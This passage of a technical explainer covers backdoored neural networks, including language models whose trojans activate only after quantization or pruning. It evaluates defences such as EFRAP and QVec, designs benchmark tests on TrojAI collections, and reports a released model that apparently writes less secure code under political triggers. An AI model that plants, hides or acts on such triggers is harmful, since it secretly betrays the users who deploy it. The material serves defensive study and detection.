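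All the triggers in this study were weak because training had not fully implanted them. In a compressed network, the trojan may have worked perfectly before rounding or pruning damaged it. The network's weights could then contain clearer traces than a half-learned trojan would leave, which would help weight analysis unless compression had blurred those traces too. A gradient search depends more on how the network responds to patterns close to the trigger, and compression can change that response even if the exact trigger still works.

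## Should the original model or the compressed one be scanned?

Pandey and Ye recommend that practitioners run detectors on the 32-bit network before quantizing it and also test the exact configuration they will deploy, at the same precision and on the same hardware.

Researchers developed most detectors on full-precision networks, which is a reason to scan the original model. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) add in *Nearest is Not Dearest* that a quantized network gives less precise outputs and passes gradients poorly, which hampers many detectors. However, some trojans lie dormant until the model is compressed, so there is also a reason to scan the compressed version. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that checks at the original precision can't rule out such trojans.

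In principle, the compressed version matters more because it is the one people will use. A trojan that compression disables can't harm them, and any trojan that survives or becomes active is present in the compressed version. Scanning that version alone would be enough if detectors worked equally well on both.

It is unclear how much worse they work, since the 8-bit failures may have come largely from the software. A buyer can also convert the rounded weights back to 32-bit numbers and scan that copy, so the scanner can compute gradients. The copy may still differ slightly from the deployed network, because some formats also round the activations and the hardware may calculate differently.

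### EFRAP: changing how weights are rounded

Scanning only the original would be safer if the buyer could compress it without activating a dormant trojan. Li and colleagues designed EFRAP (Error-guided Flipped Rounding with Activation Preservation) to do this. It decides for each weight whether to round up or down:

Q(w) = s · (⌊w / s⌋ + R), with R = 0 or 1

Here ⌊w / s⌋ is the number of whole grid steps of size s below w. Ordinary rounding picks whichever R gives the nearer grid point. Li and colleagues found that dormant trojans depend on this choice, especially for weights that lie far from any grid point. EFRAP therefore tries to round those weights the other way while keeping each layer's output on clean images close to the original.

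On the 4-bit grid used earlier, with a step of 0.127, a weight of 0.190 is normally rounded down to 0.127. Rounding it up to 0.254 instead hardly changes the error, which goes from 0.063 to 0.064. For a weight of 0.130, the same change would increase the error from 0.003 to 0.124. There is therefore much more reason for EFRAP to reverse the rounding of the first weight than of the second.

Keeping the layer outputs similar is essential to preserving clean accuracy. In one 4-bit test, reversing choices without this condition cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 96.7 to 5.7 percent, but clean accuracy also fell, from 81.3 to 51.5 percent. The complete method had an ASR of 2.3 percent and clean accuracy of 85.2 percent.

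Li and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10, each at 8 and 4 bits. EFRAP reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from at least 96 percent to between 1 and 3 percent in all six cases, and clean accuracy rose by 0.6 to 4.1 points. It needed only 1 percent of the clean images, without labels. Retraining the original model on clean images before quantizing it worked against two of the attacks but left the third with an ASR of about 99 percent.

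EFRAP did less well in some later tests. Yang and colleagues, who proposed a competing defence in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, found that it left an attack success rate of 47 percent in one 8-bit CIFAR-10 network and 39 percent in a 4-bit network trained on a harder dataset. EFRAP did well in most of their other tests, so its success seems to depend on the attack and the network.

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, by a different group (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), confirmed that EFRAP works on some dormant trojans, reducing the ASR of two 8-bit ones to about 0.6 percent. For nine ordinary trojans, however, the average ASR only fell from 97 to 89 percent, and a trojan activated by pruning still worked 99 percent of the time. Li and colleagues had excluded ordinary trojans from EFRAP's scope. EFRAP changes rounding, so it has no obvious way to stop a trojan that pruning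 activates.

### QVec: subtracting the shift

The competing defence, QVec, dates from June 2026 and corrects the weights before rounding them. It uses task arithmetic, which treats the difference between two versions of a model as a direction that changes its behaviour. QVec first quantizes the network once to measure how far each weight moves, then shifts the original weights the opposite way and quantizes again:

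δ = Q(W) − W

W′ = W − α · δ

deployed network = Q(W′)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. The weight of 0.190 has a δ of −0.063, so with α = 0.3 it moves to 0.209 and rounds up to 0.254 instead of down to 0.127. The weight of 0.130 moves only to 0.131 and still rounds to 0.127.

In this example, QVec changes the same weight that EFRAP would favour changing. More generally, on an evenly spaced grid, a weight rounds the other way if it is more than 1 / (2 · (1 + α)) steps from the nearest grid point. For α = 0.3 that is 0.385 steps, so about 23 percent of weights round differently if they are spread evenly between grid points. The two defences may therefore work for much the same reason, although only EFRAP checks each layer's output while rounding.

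Yang and colleagues tested whether the direction of the correction matters by shuffling the values of δ within each layer. The shuffled version worked less well and needed an α of about 0.8, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the unshuffled version. Random noise was also unreliable, and in one 4-bit network it left the attack success rate at 97 percent.

QVec reduced the attack success rate from 98.2 to 0.1 percent in an 8-bit network trained on CIFAR-10. In a language model that inserted the attacker's keyword into 92.9 percent of its answers once quantized to 8 bits, QVec reduced that rate to 0.07 percent, the same as in the original model. It was equally effective in one 4-bit format, but the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 38.9 to 31.9 percent. In a model that refused harmless requests after 4-bit quantization, QVec cut refusals from 60.7 to 10.3 percent, while random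 noise cut them to 3.7 percent. EFRAP did better than QVec on a 4-bit MobileNetV2 network trained on CIFAR-10.

Choosing α is harder for a buyer than for a researcher. The procedure keeps only values that preserve most of the clean accuracy, then uses triggered examples, if available, to pick the one with the lowest ASR. A buyer has no triggered examples and can't tell from clean accuracy whether the correction is strong enough, because α = 0 preserves accuracy but applies no correction. The published results may therefore be better than a buyer would get. In one 4-bit setting with a strict accuracy requirement, no value qualified, so the procedure would have deployed the network uncorrected.

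Yang and colleagues state that QVec does not address ordinary trojans. It also assumes a fixed rounding rule, so it does not cover random or adaptive rounding, and it may fail if someone fine-tunes the network extensively after quantization. If the buyer's quantization software comes from the attacker, neither QVec nor scanning the original model would protect the buyer.

*Logit-Margin Repulsion* tries to remove both ordinary and dormant trojans with one method. It first trains the network to misclassify clean images and treats the class the network still favours as the probable target. It then retrains the network so that, on clean images of other classes, the suspected class scores well below the best alternative. Finally, it prunes the final-layer inputs most affected by this retraining and briefly trains the network again. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average ASR of the nine ordinary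 trojans to 0.5 percent and that of the pruning-activated trojan to 1.5 percent.

The method always picks a suspected class, even in a clean network. Like EFRAP and QVec, it is a repair method, so the buyer can't use it to find out whether there was a trojan.

### Can mathematics rule out a dormant trojan?

A buyer would not need to scan the compressed network if compression had changed the weights too little to change its answers. Under Evans and Tanner's inequality, an answer can change only if its margin is at most √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖, where ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change in the weights and L limits how fast the scores change as the weights change.

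For a network with a single linear layer, L is simply the length of the input vector. Suppose an image has two features with values 3 and 4, so that L = √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the network chooses between two classes:

| Class | Weight for feature 1 | Weight for feature 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.889 | 0.300 | 3.87 |
| Speed limit | 0.500 | 0.450 | 3.30 |

The margin is 0.57. At 8 bits, each of the four weights moves by at most 0.0035, so ‖Δθ‖ is at most √4 · 0.0035 = 0.007. The right-hand side is then √2 · 5 · 0.007, or about 0.05, which is far below the margin. So 8-bit rounding can't change the answer for this image, however an attacker chose the weights.

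At 4 bits, each weight can move by up to 0.0635, which raises the right-hand side of the inequality to 0.90. The inequality no longer rules out a different answer, but the answer stays the same. The rounded weights are 0.889 and 0.254 for the stop sign and 0.508 and 0.508 for the speed limit, so the stop sign still scores higher, at 3.68 to 3.56.

The bound is much looser for a real network because millions of small rounding errors add up. If the errors are spread evenly, rounding n weights to a grid with step s gives ‖Δθ‖ ≈ s · √(n / 12). For the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18 and the 8-bit step of 0.007 used earlier, that is about 6.7. Evans and Tanner estimated L at about 564 for the image in their pruning test, where the margin was 2.55. With these values, the right-hand side would be about 5,300, some 2,000 times the margin. Bringing it below the margin would take roughly 19 bits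 per weight, so the bound is not useful for ordinary 8-bit quantization. It is more useful for light pruning, as the pruning test showed, but still loose.

The bound also applies to one input at a time. To rule out a dormant trojan, the buyer would have to check images that contain the trigger, but the buyer doesn't know the trigger. Checking all possible images would not work either, because some lie almost exactly between two classes, so their margin is close to zero.

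### Scanning both and comparing them

The buyer has good reason to scan both versions, because neither repair methods nor the bound can guarantee that the compressed network is safe. Scanning the original checks for ordinary trojans under the conditions most detectors were designed for. Scanning the compressed version can also find a trojan that compression has activated.

If a detector flags the original model but not the compressed one, compression may have disabled the trojan or only caused the detector to miss it. A buyer who has recovered a trigger from the original can test it on the compressed model. If the trigger still works, the detector missed the trojan. If it fails, the compressed model may still respond to the attacker's own trigger, which may differ from the recovered one.

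If only the compressed model looks suspicious, the buyer can test the trigger recovered from it on the original. If a small pattern changes nearly every answer in an 8-bit network but almost none in the original, that would be strong evidence of a dormant trojan, since the two should behave almost identically. The evidence would be weaker at 4 bits because ordinary rounding errors are larger.

Comparing the two versions' answers is especially useful when quantization itself is the trigger. In the keyword example, a buyer without a trojan detector could run 50 ordinary prompts through both models and would expect about 46 altered answers from the compressed model and none from the original.

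*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) uses a similar comparison to check language-model adapters. The defender runs the same adapter on the full-precision model and on the exact quantized model to be deployed, then checks both sets of decisions against the correct answers. The adapter fails the check if the quantized model makes more new errors than is acceptable for the task. The malicious adapter's weight statistics were close to those of a harmless one, so analysing weights alone could easily have missed it.

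A dormant trojan that needs a sticker or a phrase as well as compression is harder to expose, because the original and compressed models may agree on every clean input. Comparing their accuracy may not help. In one network from *Logit-Margin Repulsion*, pruning half the weights raised the attack success rate from 0.4 to 99.99 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 90.9 to 81.7 percent. The buyer would see only the drop in accuracy, which ordinary pruning can also cause.

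The networks' internal activations may reveal more. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) report in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* that quantization shifts the activations of trojan-related neurons even on clean images, though less than on triggered ones. Ordinary rounding shifts activations too, so the buyer would need to know how large a shift is normal, for example by measuring it in clean networks of the same type compressed the same way.

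Scanning both versions doesn't cover compressed versions that the buyer did not make. Dardini and colleagues found that whether a dormant trojan becomes active depends on the quantization method and the model's architecture, not just the number of bits. A clean result for one 4-bit format therefore doesn't rule out an active trojan in another 4-bit format, or in a version that someone prunes first. If a software update changes the rounding, or an engineer compresses the original again for a smaller device, the new version needs its own scan. Detectors may also miss a trojan in both versions, and comparing the two would not reveal it if it works equally well in each.

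## How can a labelled collection be used to test a compression method?

Researchers can use a collection with known triggers to measure what a compression method does to trojans, which a buyer with one suspicious model can't do. The design below combines steps from several published studies and competitions and is not an established standard. It is based mainly on Pandey and Ye's procedure, with clean networks and other controls added.

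### Before compression

The tester starts with trojaned and clean models that have the same architectures and do the same task. The clean models show what compression does to a network that has no trojan. If compressed clean models start to favour one class, the tester can't attribute the same change in a compressed trojaned model to its trojan.

Next, the tester confirms that each trojan works before compression. Pandey and Ye accepted only networks with a clean accuracy above 85 percent and an attack success rate (ASR) above 95 percent. If a trigger works on 40 percent of images before compression and 38 percent afterwards, compression has hardly changed it, but someone who measured only the compressed model might think that compression had nearly disabled a strong trojan. This check is essential with the leftover models that NIST released, because some never met NIST's standards.

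A dormant trojan would fail the check because its trigger doesn't work before compression. To test whether a compression method activates dormant trojans, the tester needs a separate group of models made for that purpose, whose attack success rate (ASR) before compression is close to a clean model's.

The tester then compresses the same layers of every model to the same number of bits, using the same clean images if the method needs them to choose its rounding grid. Otherwise a difference between the clean and trojaned groups could come from these settings. The tester should also count how many weights changed, because Pandey and Ye's 8-bit networks were probably almost entirely uncompressed.

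### True trigger, wrong trigger, no trigger

The tester runs the original and compressed versions of each model on the same images three times: with the true trigger, with a wrong one and with none. Each time, the tester records how often each version predicts the attacker's target class. The run without a trigger also gives the clean accuracy.

A wrong trigger should resemble the true one, for example a polygon of the same size and shape in another colour. If the wrong trigger works as well as the true one, the model is reacting to patches in general. In their distillation experiment on text, Sumit and colleagues used other two-letter strings as wrong triggers.

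The invented results below show how to read the three measurements together. Each result is the share of images from other classes that a compressed model assigns to the target class.

| True trigger | Wrong trigger | No trigger | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 1% | The trojan still works |
| 2% | 2% | 1% | The planted trigger no longer works |
| 70% | 65% | 1% | The model reacts to almost any patch |
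| 96% | 95% | 95% | The model is broken and nearly always chooses the target class |

Some TrojAI collections suit the wrong-trigger control well. The evaluators trained the models in NIST's *image-classification-sep2022* on many correctly labelled images with wrong triggers, so the original models should ignore wrong triggers. If a compressed model responds to one, compression has made the trojan easier to set off, perhaps by accident. The attack success rate (ASR) for the true trigger would not reveal this.

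### What a clean model would score

A clean model rarely has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. In the 2022 challenge, Mazeika and colleagues measured ASR on a test set in which every image carried the trigger. If that set includes images that already belong to the target class, a clean network will classify most of them correctly, and each will count as a successful attack. Its ASR would then be about 10 percent with ten equally common classes and about 2 percent with 43.

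Leaving out the images that belong to the target class lowers this baseline, but a clean network will still misclassify some other images as the target class by chance. Pandey and Ye's CIFAR-10 network misclassified 9.2 percent of ordinary photographs at full precision and 47.3 percent at 4 bits. If a clean network made as many errors and spread them evenly over the nine wrong classes, its ASR would be about 1 percent at full precision and about 5 percent at 4 bits. Because the baseline can rise as compression damages a model, the tester should measure it on clean models compressed in the same way.

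### Running the detectors

The tester also runs each detector on the original and compressed versions of every model, including the clean ones, using settings and a cut-off fixed in advance. The clean models show whether compression causes false alarms. Without them, a detector that flagged every compressed model would appear to work, because it would catch all the trojans, even though it couldn't tell trojaned models from clean ones.

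A detector that learns from examples needs separate training and test models, and the original and compressed versions of a model have to stay in the same group. If the detector trained on the original version of model 17 and then had to classify the compressed version, it might recognise the model rather than the trojan. Training one copy of the detector on original models and another on compressed ones is also useful. If only the second copy works on compressed models, compression has changed the signs of a trojan without removing them.

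Detectors that search for a trigger often start from random patterns, so two scans of the same model can give different verdicts. Scanning the original models twice shows how many verdicts change without compression.

The tester should report results separately for models in which the trigger still works and models in which it does not, because a lost detection is clearly a mistake only in the first group.

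### The Fidelity score

TrojAI needed a single number to rank programs that try to remove trojans, and Reese and colleagues define it as

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

The first factor is the relative fall in ASR, and the second is the share of clean accuracy that remains. A score of 1 means that the trigger never works and the model is as accurate as before. For language models, the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, replaces clean accuracy. A clean model has no trojan to remove, so the evaluators set the first factor to 1, and only lost accuracy lowers the program's score.

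The same formula can describe a compression method. For Pandey and Ye's 4-bit CIFAR-10 network, the ASR fell from 99.8 to 91.0 percent, a relative fall of 0.088. Clean accuracy fell from 90.8 to 52.7 percent, so the network kept 0.580 of it. The Fidelity is 0.088 × 0.580, or about 0.05. The table compares this with their 4-bit traffic-sign network and three invented results:

| Network | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after | Fidelity |
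|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 99.8%, 91.0% | 90.8%, 52.7% | 0.05 |
| Traffic signs, 4 bits | 99.4%, 99.3% | 96.0%, 95.6% | 0.001 |
| Invented: success | 98%, 12% | 92%, 90% | 0.86 |
| Invented: half as many successful attacks | 98%, 49% | 92%, 92% | 0.50 |
| Invented: no attacks, half the accuracy | 98%, 0% | 92%, 46% | 0.50 |

The CIFAR-10 network is too inaccurate to use and its trigger still works on nine images in ten, yet it scores higher than the traffic-sign network. Fidelity measures how well a method removes trojans, so a method that compresses a model almost perfectly but leaves the trojan alone gets no credit. The models in the last two rows have the same score, but one is accurate and responds to the trigger about half the time, while the other has no working trigger and gets most ordinary images wrong.

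The formula also doesn't account for the baseline ASR. On a ten-class test set that includes the target class, a model with the trojan completely removed would still have an ASR of about 10 percent, so the highest possible Fidelity would be about 0.90. The 12 percent in the invented example of success would mean that the trojan was almost entirely gone if the tester used such a test set, but that a weak trojan had survived if the tester left out the target class.

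For dormant trojans, the formula gives misleading scores because the ASR before compression is close to zero. Pruning raised the ASR of the network in *Logit-Margin Repulsion* from 0.4 to 99.99 percent, which would give a Fidelity of about −224. If the ASR had started at 0.2 percent, the score would be about twice as far below zero, although the trojan would be equally dangerous. Testers should therefore publish the ASR and clean accuracy before and after compression, along with the baseline, whether or not they also calculate Fidelity.

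### How many images and how many models

Suppose the trigger fails on all 300 test images after compression. This doesn't prove that it never works. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n randomly chosen images is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the trigger never succeeds in 300 images, the upper bound on its success rate is about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. For n images with no successes, the bound is approximately 3/n. Any success raises the bound, and three in 300 would raise it to about 2.6 percent.

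These 300 images test only one model, so the tester has to count models to learn about the compression method. The September 2022 image collection has 288 training models, 144 of them trojaned. If the trojan survived in none of the 144, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 2.1 percent on the share of such models in which it would survive.

All 300 images pass through the same weights in a given model, so if rounding happens to leave that model's trojan intact, the trigger will probably work on most of its images. Testing 144 models on 300 images each therefore does not amount to 43,200 independent tests, and the bound of 0.007 percent that would follow from that number is not valid. Testing more images measures a model's ASR more precisely but provides no information about other models.

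The number of independent cases can be smaller still. Some models in this collection have two or four triggers in the same weights. The simplest solution is to count each model as one case and record a survival if any of its triggers still works. Students distilled from the same teacher are also not independent tests of different trojans. The collection uses three architectures, and if each accounts for 48 of the trojaned models, finding no survivors in one architecture only bounds its survival rate at 6 percent.

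Testers also need to define "survived" before the test. A trojan could count as having survived if the compressed model's attack success rate (ASR) is clearly higher than that of clean models compressed in the same way. Testers who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could set it so that a few surviving trojans counted as removed.

Each compressed model should be compared with its own original. Models differ a great deal in how easy their trojans are to detect, and pairing them this way removes that variation from the comparison. For example, a detector might find 80 of 100 trojans before compression and 72 afterwards. If those counts came from two separate groups of 100 models, the difference could easily be due to chance.

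With pairs, the tester can look at the models whose verdict changed. If the detector lost ten detections and gained two, the change is probably real, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. If it lost 18 and gained ten, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a study publishes only the totals, 80 and 72.

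### Which collections have what the test needs

The test needs labels, the exact triggers and enough clean data to measure accuracy. Distillation and some kinds of quantization also need data for training. The main public collections each lack some of this:

| Collection | Which models are trojaned? | Trigger | Images or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI images, September 2022 | Labelled | Picture of each trigger, settings and 20 marked images per trigger | 20 clean images per model |
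| TrojAI language models, trojan-removal round, October 2024 | Labelled | Settings file for each model | 100 test prompts per model |
| 2022 challenge, detection | Labelled for training and validation networks | Not in the labels | Public image datasets |
| 2022 challenge, target label | All trojaned | Target class only, for training and validation networks | Public image datasets |
| 2022 challenge, trigger synthesis | All trojaned | Position and shape only, for training and validation networks | Public image datasets |
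| 2022 challenge, evasion | 200 clean networks; the tester trains the trojaned ones | Full trigger and target class for 200 networks | Public image dataset |

The TrojAI image collection is the best match. NIST has since also released its test and holdout models, bringing the total to 720, half of them trojaned. If no trojan survived compression in the 360 trojaned models, the upper bound on the survival rate would fall to about 0.8 percent.

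The 20 marked images per trigger are too few, because even if the trigger fails on all of them, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate is 14 percent. The images also come from the model's own training data, so they may not represent new ones. The tester would have to paste the trigger onto other images, following any condition on its position, colour or texture. The collection does not include the full training set, so distilling these models would require making similar images from street scenes in Cityscapes, the public dataset that NIST used.

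The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge uses images from standard public datasets, so measuring clean accuracy or distilling a network is easy. But the detection-track labels only mark each network as "trojaned" or "clean", which is enough to compare detectors before and after compression but not to measure the attack success rate. The trigger-synthesis labels leave out the patch's colours, and colours found by a search might react to compression differently from the planted ones.

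The evasion track is useful for testing a compression method because its organisers published 200 clean digit classifiers and 200 specifications, each with a trigger and a target class. A tester who trained a trojaned network to each specification would have 400 networks, half of them clean, with every trigger known. All of them would be small networks that classify handwritten digits, so the results might not apply to larger models.

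### TrojAI's trojan-removal rounds

The nearest existing test is TrojAI's pair of rounds on removing trojans, which it calls mitigation. NIST gave each team's software a model without saying whether it was trojaned. The software returned an altered model, and NIST measured it on ordinary and triggered inputs. Replacing that software with a compression method would give most of the design described above. The rounds included clean models, but the Fidelity score has no wrong-trigger control, and the rounds did not test whether detectors still worked on the altered models.

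For images, NIST used 24 test models and released a training set of 288 models, or 287 by Reese and colleagues' count. NIST has since released the test models too. The final report compares three methods:

| Method | ASR afterwards | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
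| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 or 0.94 |

The report gives two different figures for the last method, one in a table and one in the text. If half of the models were trojaned and all were nearly perfect beforehand, a trojaned model would score about 0.93 × 0.96 = 0.89 and a clean one 0.98, for an average of 0.94. The same calculation reproduces the other two scores, so 0.94 is probably correct.

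Pruning is the only compression method of the three, though here it was used to remove trojans, not to save memory. It disabled many of the triggers, but the clean models were then right only about half the time. The other two methods, from SRI, leave the model at its original size. They use a second network that compares each input's activations with those of 300 reference images, then either rejects the input or corrects the activations. That network was trained using trojaned models and examples of their triggers, which a buyer would not normally have.

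The language-model round was harder. According to NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, the evaluators fine-tuned two open models, with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts each. They aimed for an ASR of 50, 80 or 95 percent, give or take 10 percent, so this collection deliberately includes the weaker trojans that are rare in most TrojAI rounds. The trigger could appear anywhere in the prompt. Programs had an hour per model and could not see the test prompts. The leaderboard in the final report lists seven entries, including these six:

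| Entry | Mean ASR afterwards | Mean MMLU afterwards | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 66% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
| SRI | 59% | 52.3% | 0.51 |
| trojai-example | 76% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
| Perspecta-IUB | 76% | 55.4% | 0.42 |
| SRI-SBU | 41% | 25.1% | 0.30 |
| PL-GIFT | 58% | 23.4% | 0.22 |

The triggers still worked about two times in three after the best entry was applied. Its score of 0.52 also overstates its success, because clean models earn points when a program leaves them unchanged. The separate MMLU averages for clean and trojaned models imply that 12 of the 21 test models were trojaned and nine were clean. A program that did nothing would therefore score 9/21, or about 0.43, which is higher than three of these entries scored. On the trojaned models alone, the best entry's average Fidelity was probably below 0.2.

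The SRI-SBU entry had the lowest ASR, but its average MMLU score was no better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. It still scored 0.30 because the formula treats 25 percent on MMLU as over 40 percent of the original ability, when it is really none. PL-GIFT's models also fell to the level of guessing, yet their triggers worked more than half the time, so a trojan can survive severe damage to a language model.

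Pruning in the image round and the best entry in the language round both scored 0.52. Pruning removed most of the trojans' effect but ruined many of the models. The best language entry did little damage to the models but left most of the trojans working.

Both rounds are too small to show that a method is reliable. Even if no trojan survived in the 12 trojaned test models, trojans could still survive in up to 22 percent of such models. NIST's 100 test prompts per model are also few. If the trigger fails on all 100, it could still work on up to 3 percent of such prompts for that model.

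One removal method in the final report, MergeGuard from the University of California San Diego, is itself a form of compression. It gradually makes the response between two neighbouring layers linear, so that a single layer can replace both. Reese and colleagues report that this can cut a transformer's parameters by up to 15 percent without loss of accuracy, and that it removes layers associated with the trojan. The design above could check how much of the benefit comes from the merging itself, by measuring the ASR before and after merging and comparing the result with ordinary pruning to the same size.

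### Why a pass covers only the implanted trigger

Even if a method passes, with every trojan in 144 models disabled, clean accuracy almost unchanged and no effect from the wrong triggers, the tester has tried only the planted triggers and a few wrong ones. Compression might disable the planted trigger but not others that the planting created by accident. A natural trojan, a similar weakness that a model acquires from ordinary training, may also survive unnoticed, since nobody has a list of such weaknesses to test.

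The tester can also run trigger inversion on the compressed models and try any patterns it finds on fresh images. A pattern that works would show that a model that passed still responds to a trigger, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the model is clean.

The bound of 2.1 percent also assumes that future trojans resemble those in the collection. TrojAI's evaluators did not design their trojans to survive a particular compression method, but an attacker could. Pandey and Ye cite RIBAC, a 2022 study by Phan and colleagues on making trojans that withstand compression. An attacker who knows that buyers round their models to 4 bits can include that rounding in training and keep only a trojan that still works afterwards. A collection without such trojans can't be used to measure how well the method works against them.

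A failure is easier to interpret. If the planted trigger still works in even a few accurate compressed models, and the wrong triggers don't, the compression method can't be relied on to remove trojans, even if it removed them from all the others.

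## What does a benchmark score say about screening real models?

The makers of the test datasets planted every trigger themselves, recorded it and checked that it worked. Triggers in real models may look quite different. IARPA points out that an attacker could use something that exists naturally in the world, provided it appears only when the attacker wants the model to fail. A classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues could learn to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Trojans can also arise naturally from ordinary training, and nobody has recorded what triggers them or how often those triggers work.

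### Clean models that look trojaned

TrojAI's evaluators took precautions against misclassification and adversarial examples, but the detectors still raised so many false alarms that the teams had to write filters to remove them, according to Reese and colleagues. Many of these alarms came from ordinary misclassification. A buyer will probably see more of this kind, because models from elsewhere have not passed TrojAI's accuracy checks.

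In the test sets of the first twelve rounds, the evaluators also picked out every clean model that at least half of the teams misjudged with their best detector. These models made up 4 to 14 percent of the clean ones in nine rounds and 1 to 3 percent in the other three.

The fifth round's figure of 36 such models out of 252, one of the highest, is doubtful. In that round, the sentiment round of March 2021, the evaluators accidentally put triggers into 47 supposedly clean test models, so some of the 36 may be real trojans that the detectors found. Without that round, the share is 90 of 1,478, or about 6 percent.

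In several rounds, the misjudged clean models had received stronger adversarial training than other clean models, and in the fourth round this was the only recorded property that distinguished them. Adversarial training should help to separate triggers from adversarial patterns, but it may have made some clean models look suspicious. This is only a correlation, and many models with the same settings were not misjudged.

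Another experiment used the September 2022 traffic-sign classifiers to test whether clean models contain natural trojans. The evaluators optimised patches to fool each model and compared the results for clean and trojaned ones. A background patch of 48 by 48 pixels, covering only 3.5 percent of the picture, reliably fooled both kinds. The evaluators think the models classified the patch as if it were the main sign. A fairly small patch that changes a model's answer is therefore weak evidence of a trojan.

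Patches the size of the planted triggers, 5 to 15 percent of the sign, worked less reliably. The highest success rates, above 80 percent, occurred in trojaned models, where the optimisation had often rediscovered a planted trigger. When such a patch was optimised for a class with a planted trigger, the model predicted that trigger's target class 73 percent of the time.

The evaluators concluded that natural weaknesses exist but are less severe than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. They also concluded that these weaknesses did not appear to distort the program's scores. The final report's closing chapter, however, states that such weaknesses often caused false alarms. The experiments don't establish this, because the evaluators did not show that the clean models with the strongest weaknesses were the ones that detectors misjudged.

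A natural trojan can also be an ordinary feature of a scene. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that learns to associate football pitches with schools. Someone who wanted to hide a military base from it could build a pitch there. To look for such weaknesses, the evaluators compared a model's error rates on pictures of the same class with and without a given feature:

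z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of pictures in each, and p* is the error rate in both groups together. If a model misclassifies 20 percent of 500 pictures with the feature and 40 percent of 500 without it, z is −6.9, much further from zero than chance would normally produce.

They applied this to a model that sorts satellite pictures into about 60 classes. For military facilities, z reached −14.3 when they compared pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with all the others. They had searched many time windows for the largest difference, but that alone would be unlikely to produce such an extreme value. But the hour may not be the cause. The method assumes that features such as time and location are independent, and satellites may photograph certain regions at certain hours. An attacker could exploit the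 weakness only by controlling whatever causes the errors.

### Would a person recognise the trigger?

If a detector recovers a possible trigger, the buyer can inspect it. A 2024 competition at the SaTML conference, separate from the one with poisoned chat models, tested whether people could recognise such reconstructions. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a single image classifier with 16 trojans. Four respond to a patch, four to a style (the whole picture redrawn in a certain texture), and eight to an ordinary object in the scene.

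The organisers disclosed 12 of the triggers, and entrants had to produce pictures or captions to help other people identify them. For each trigger, 100 people chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Reese and colleagues give the full results for FEUD, which came second and was entered by TrojAI's own test team. FEUD recovers a pattern by gradient search, describes it in words, and then uses an image generator to make the pattern look more natural.

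| Trigger | Type | Attack success rate | People who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | Patch | 93.3% | 92% |
| Smiley emoji | Patch | 95.8% | 82% |
| Green star | Patch | 98.0% | 45% |
| Strawberry | Patch | 92.0% | 17% |
| Jellybeans | Style | 96.0% | 27% |
| Jaguar | Style | 98.1% | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Style | 100% | 5% |
| Wood grain | Style | 82.0% | 5% |
| Sandwich | Object | 37.2% | 88% |
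| Fork | Object | 30.8% | 85% |
| Donut | Object | 42.8% | 76% |
| Apple | Object | 38.7% | 3% |

The average is 59 percent for patches, 63 percent for objects and 12.5 percent for styles, which is no better than guessing for styles. A trojan's strength is a poor guide to how recognisable its trigger will be. The elephant-skin trigger always worked, but hardly anyone recognised it. Most people recognised the fork, which worked less than a third of the time.

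For elephant skin, the 5 percent is below chance, so the reconstruction probably misled people. The trigger makes the model answer "ice cream", and FEUD's caption described a plate of food with a banana. FEUD seems to have recovered features of the target class instead of the trigger. An analyst who saw food in a reconstruction for "ice cream" would probably conclude that the model was working normally.

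None of the nine methods tested in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), the benchmark on which the competition was based, could reconstruct style triggers in general. The test was easier than real screening, because people chose from a list that included the right answer and the entrants knew the model had trojans. Casper and colleagues call such tests a "basic sanity check".

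The remaining four triggers, which were secret, were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. They worked between 17.6 and 40.0 percent of the time. Two of the five entries identified all four, so current methods can find ordinary objects that act as triggers, even weak ones. But a buyer who found that carrots make a classifier output "drum" could not tell from this behaviour whether someone had planted the association or the model had learned it by accident.

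### Trigger-like behaviour in a released model

The same uncertainty about intent arose with DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike reported that the model writes less secure code when its instructions mention certain political subjects.

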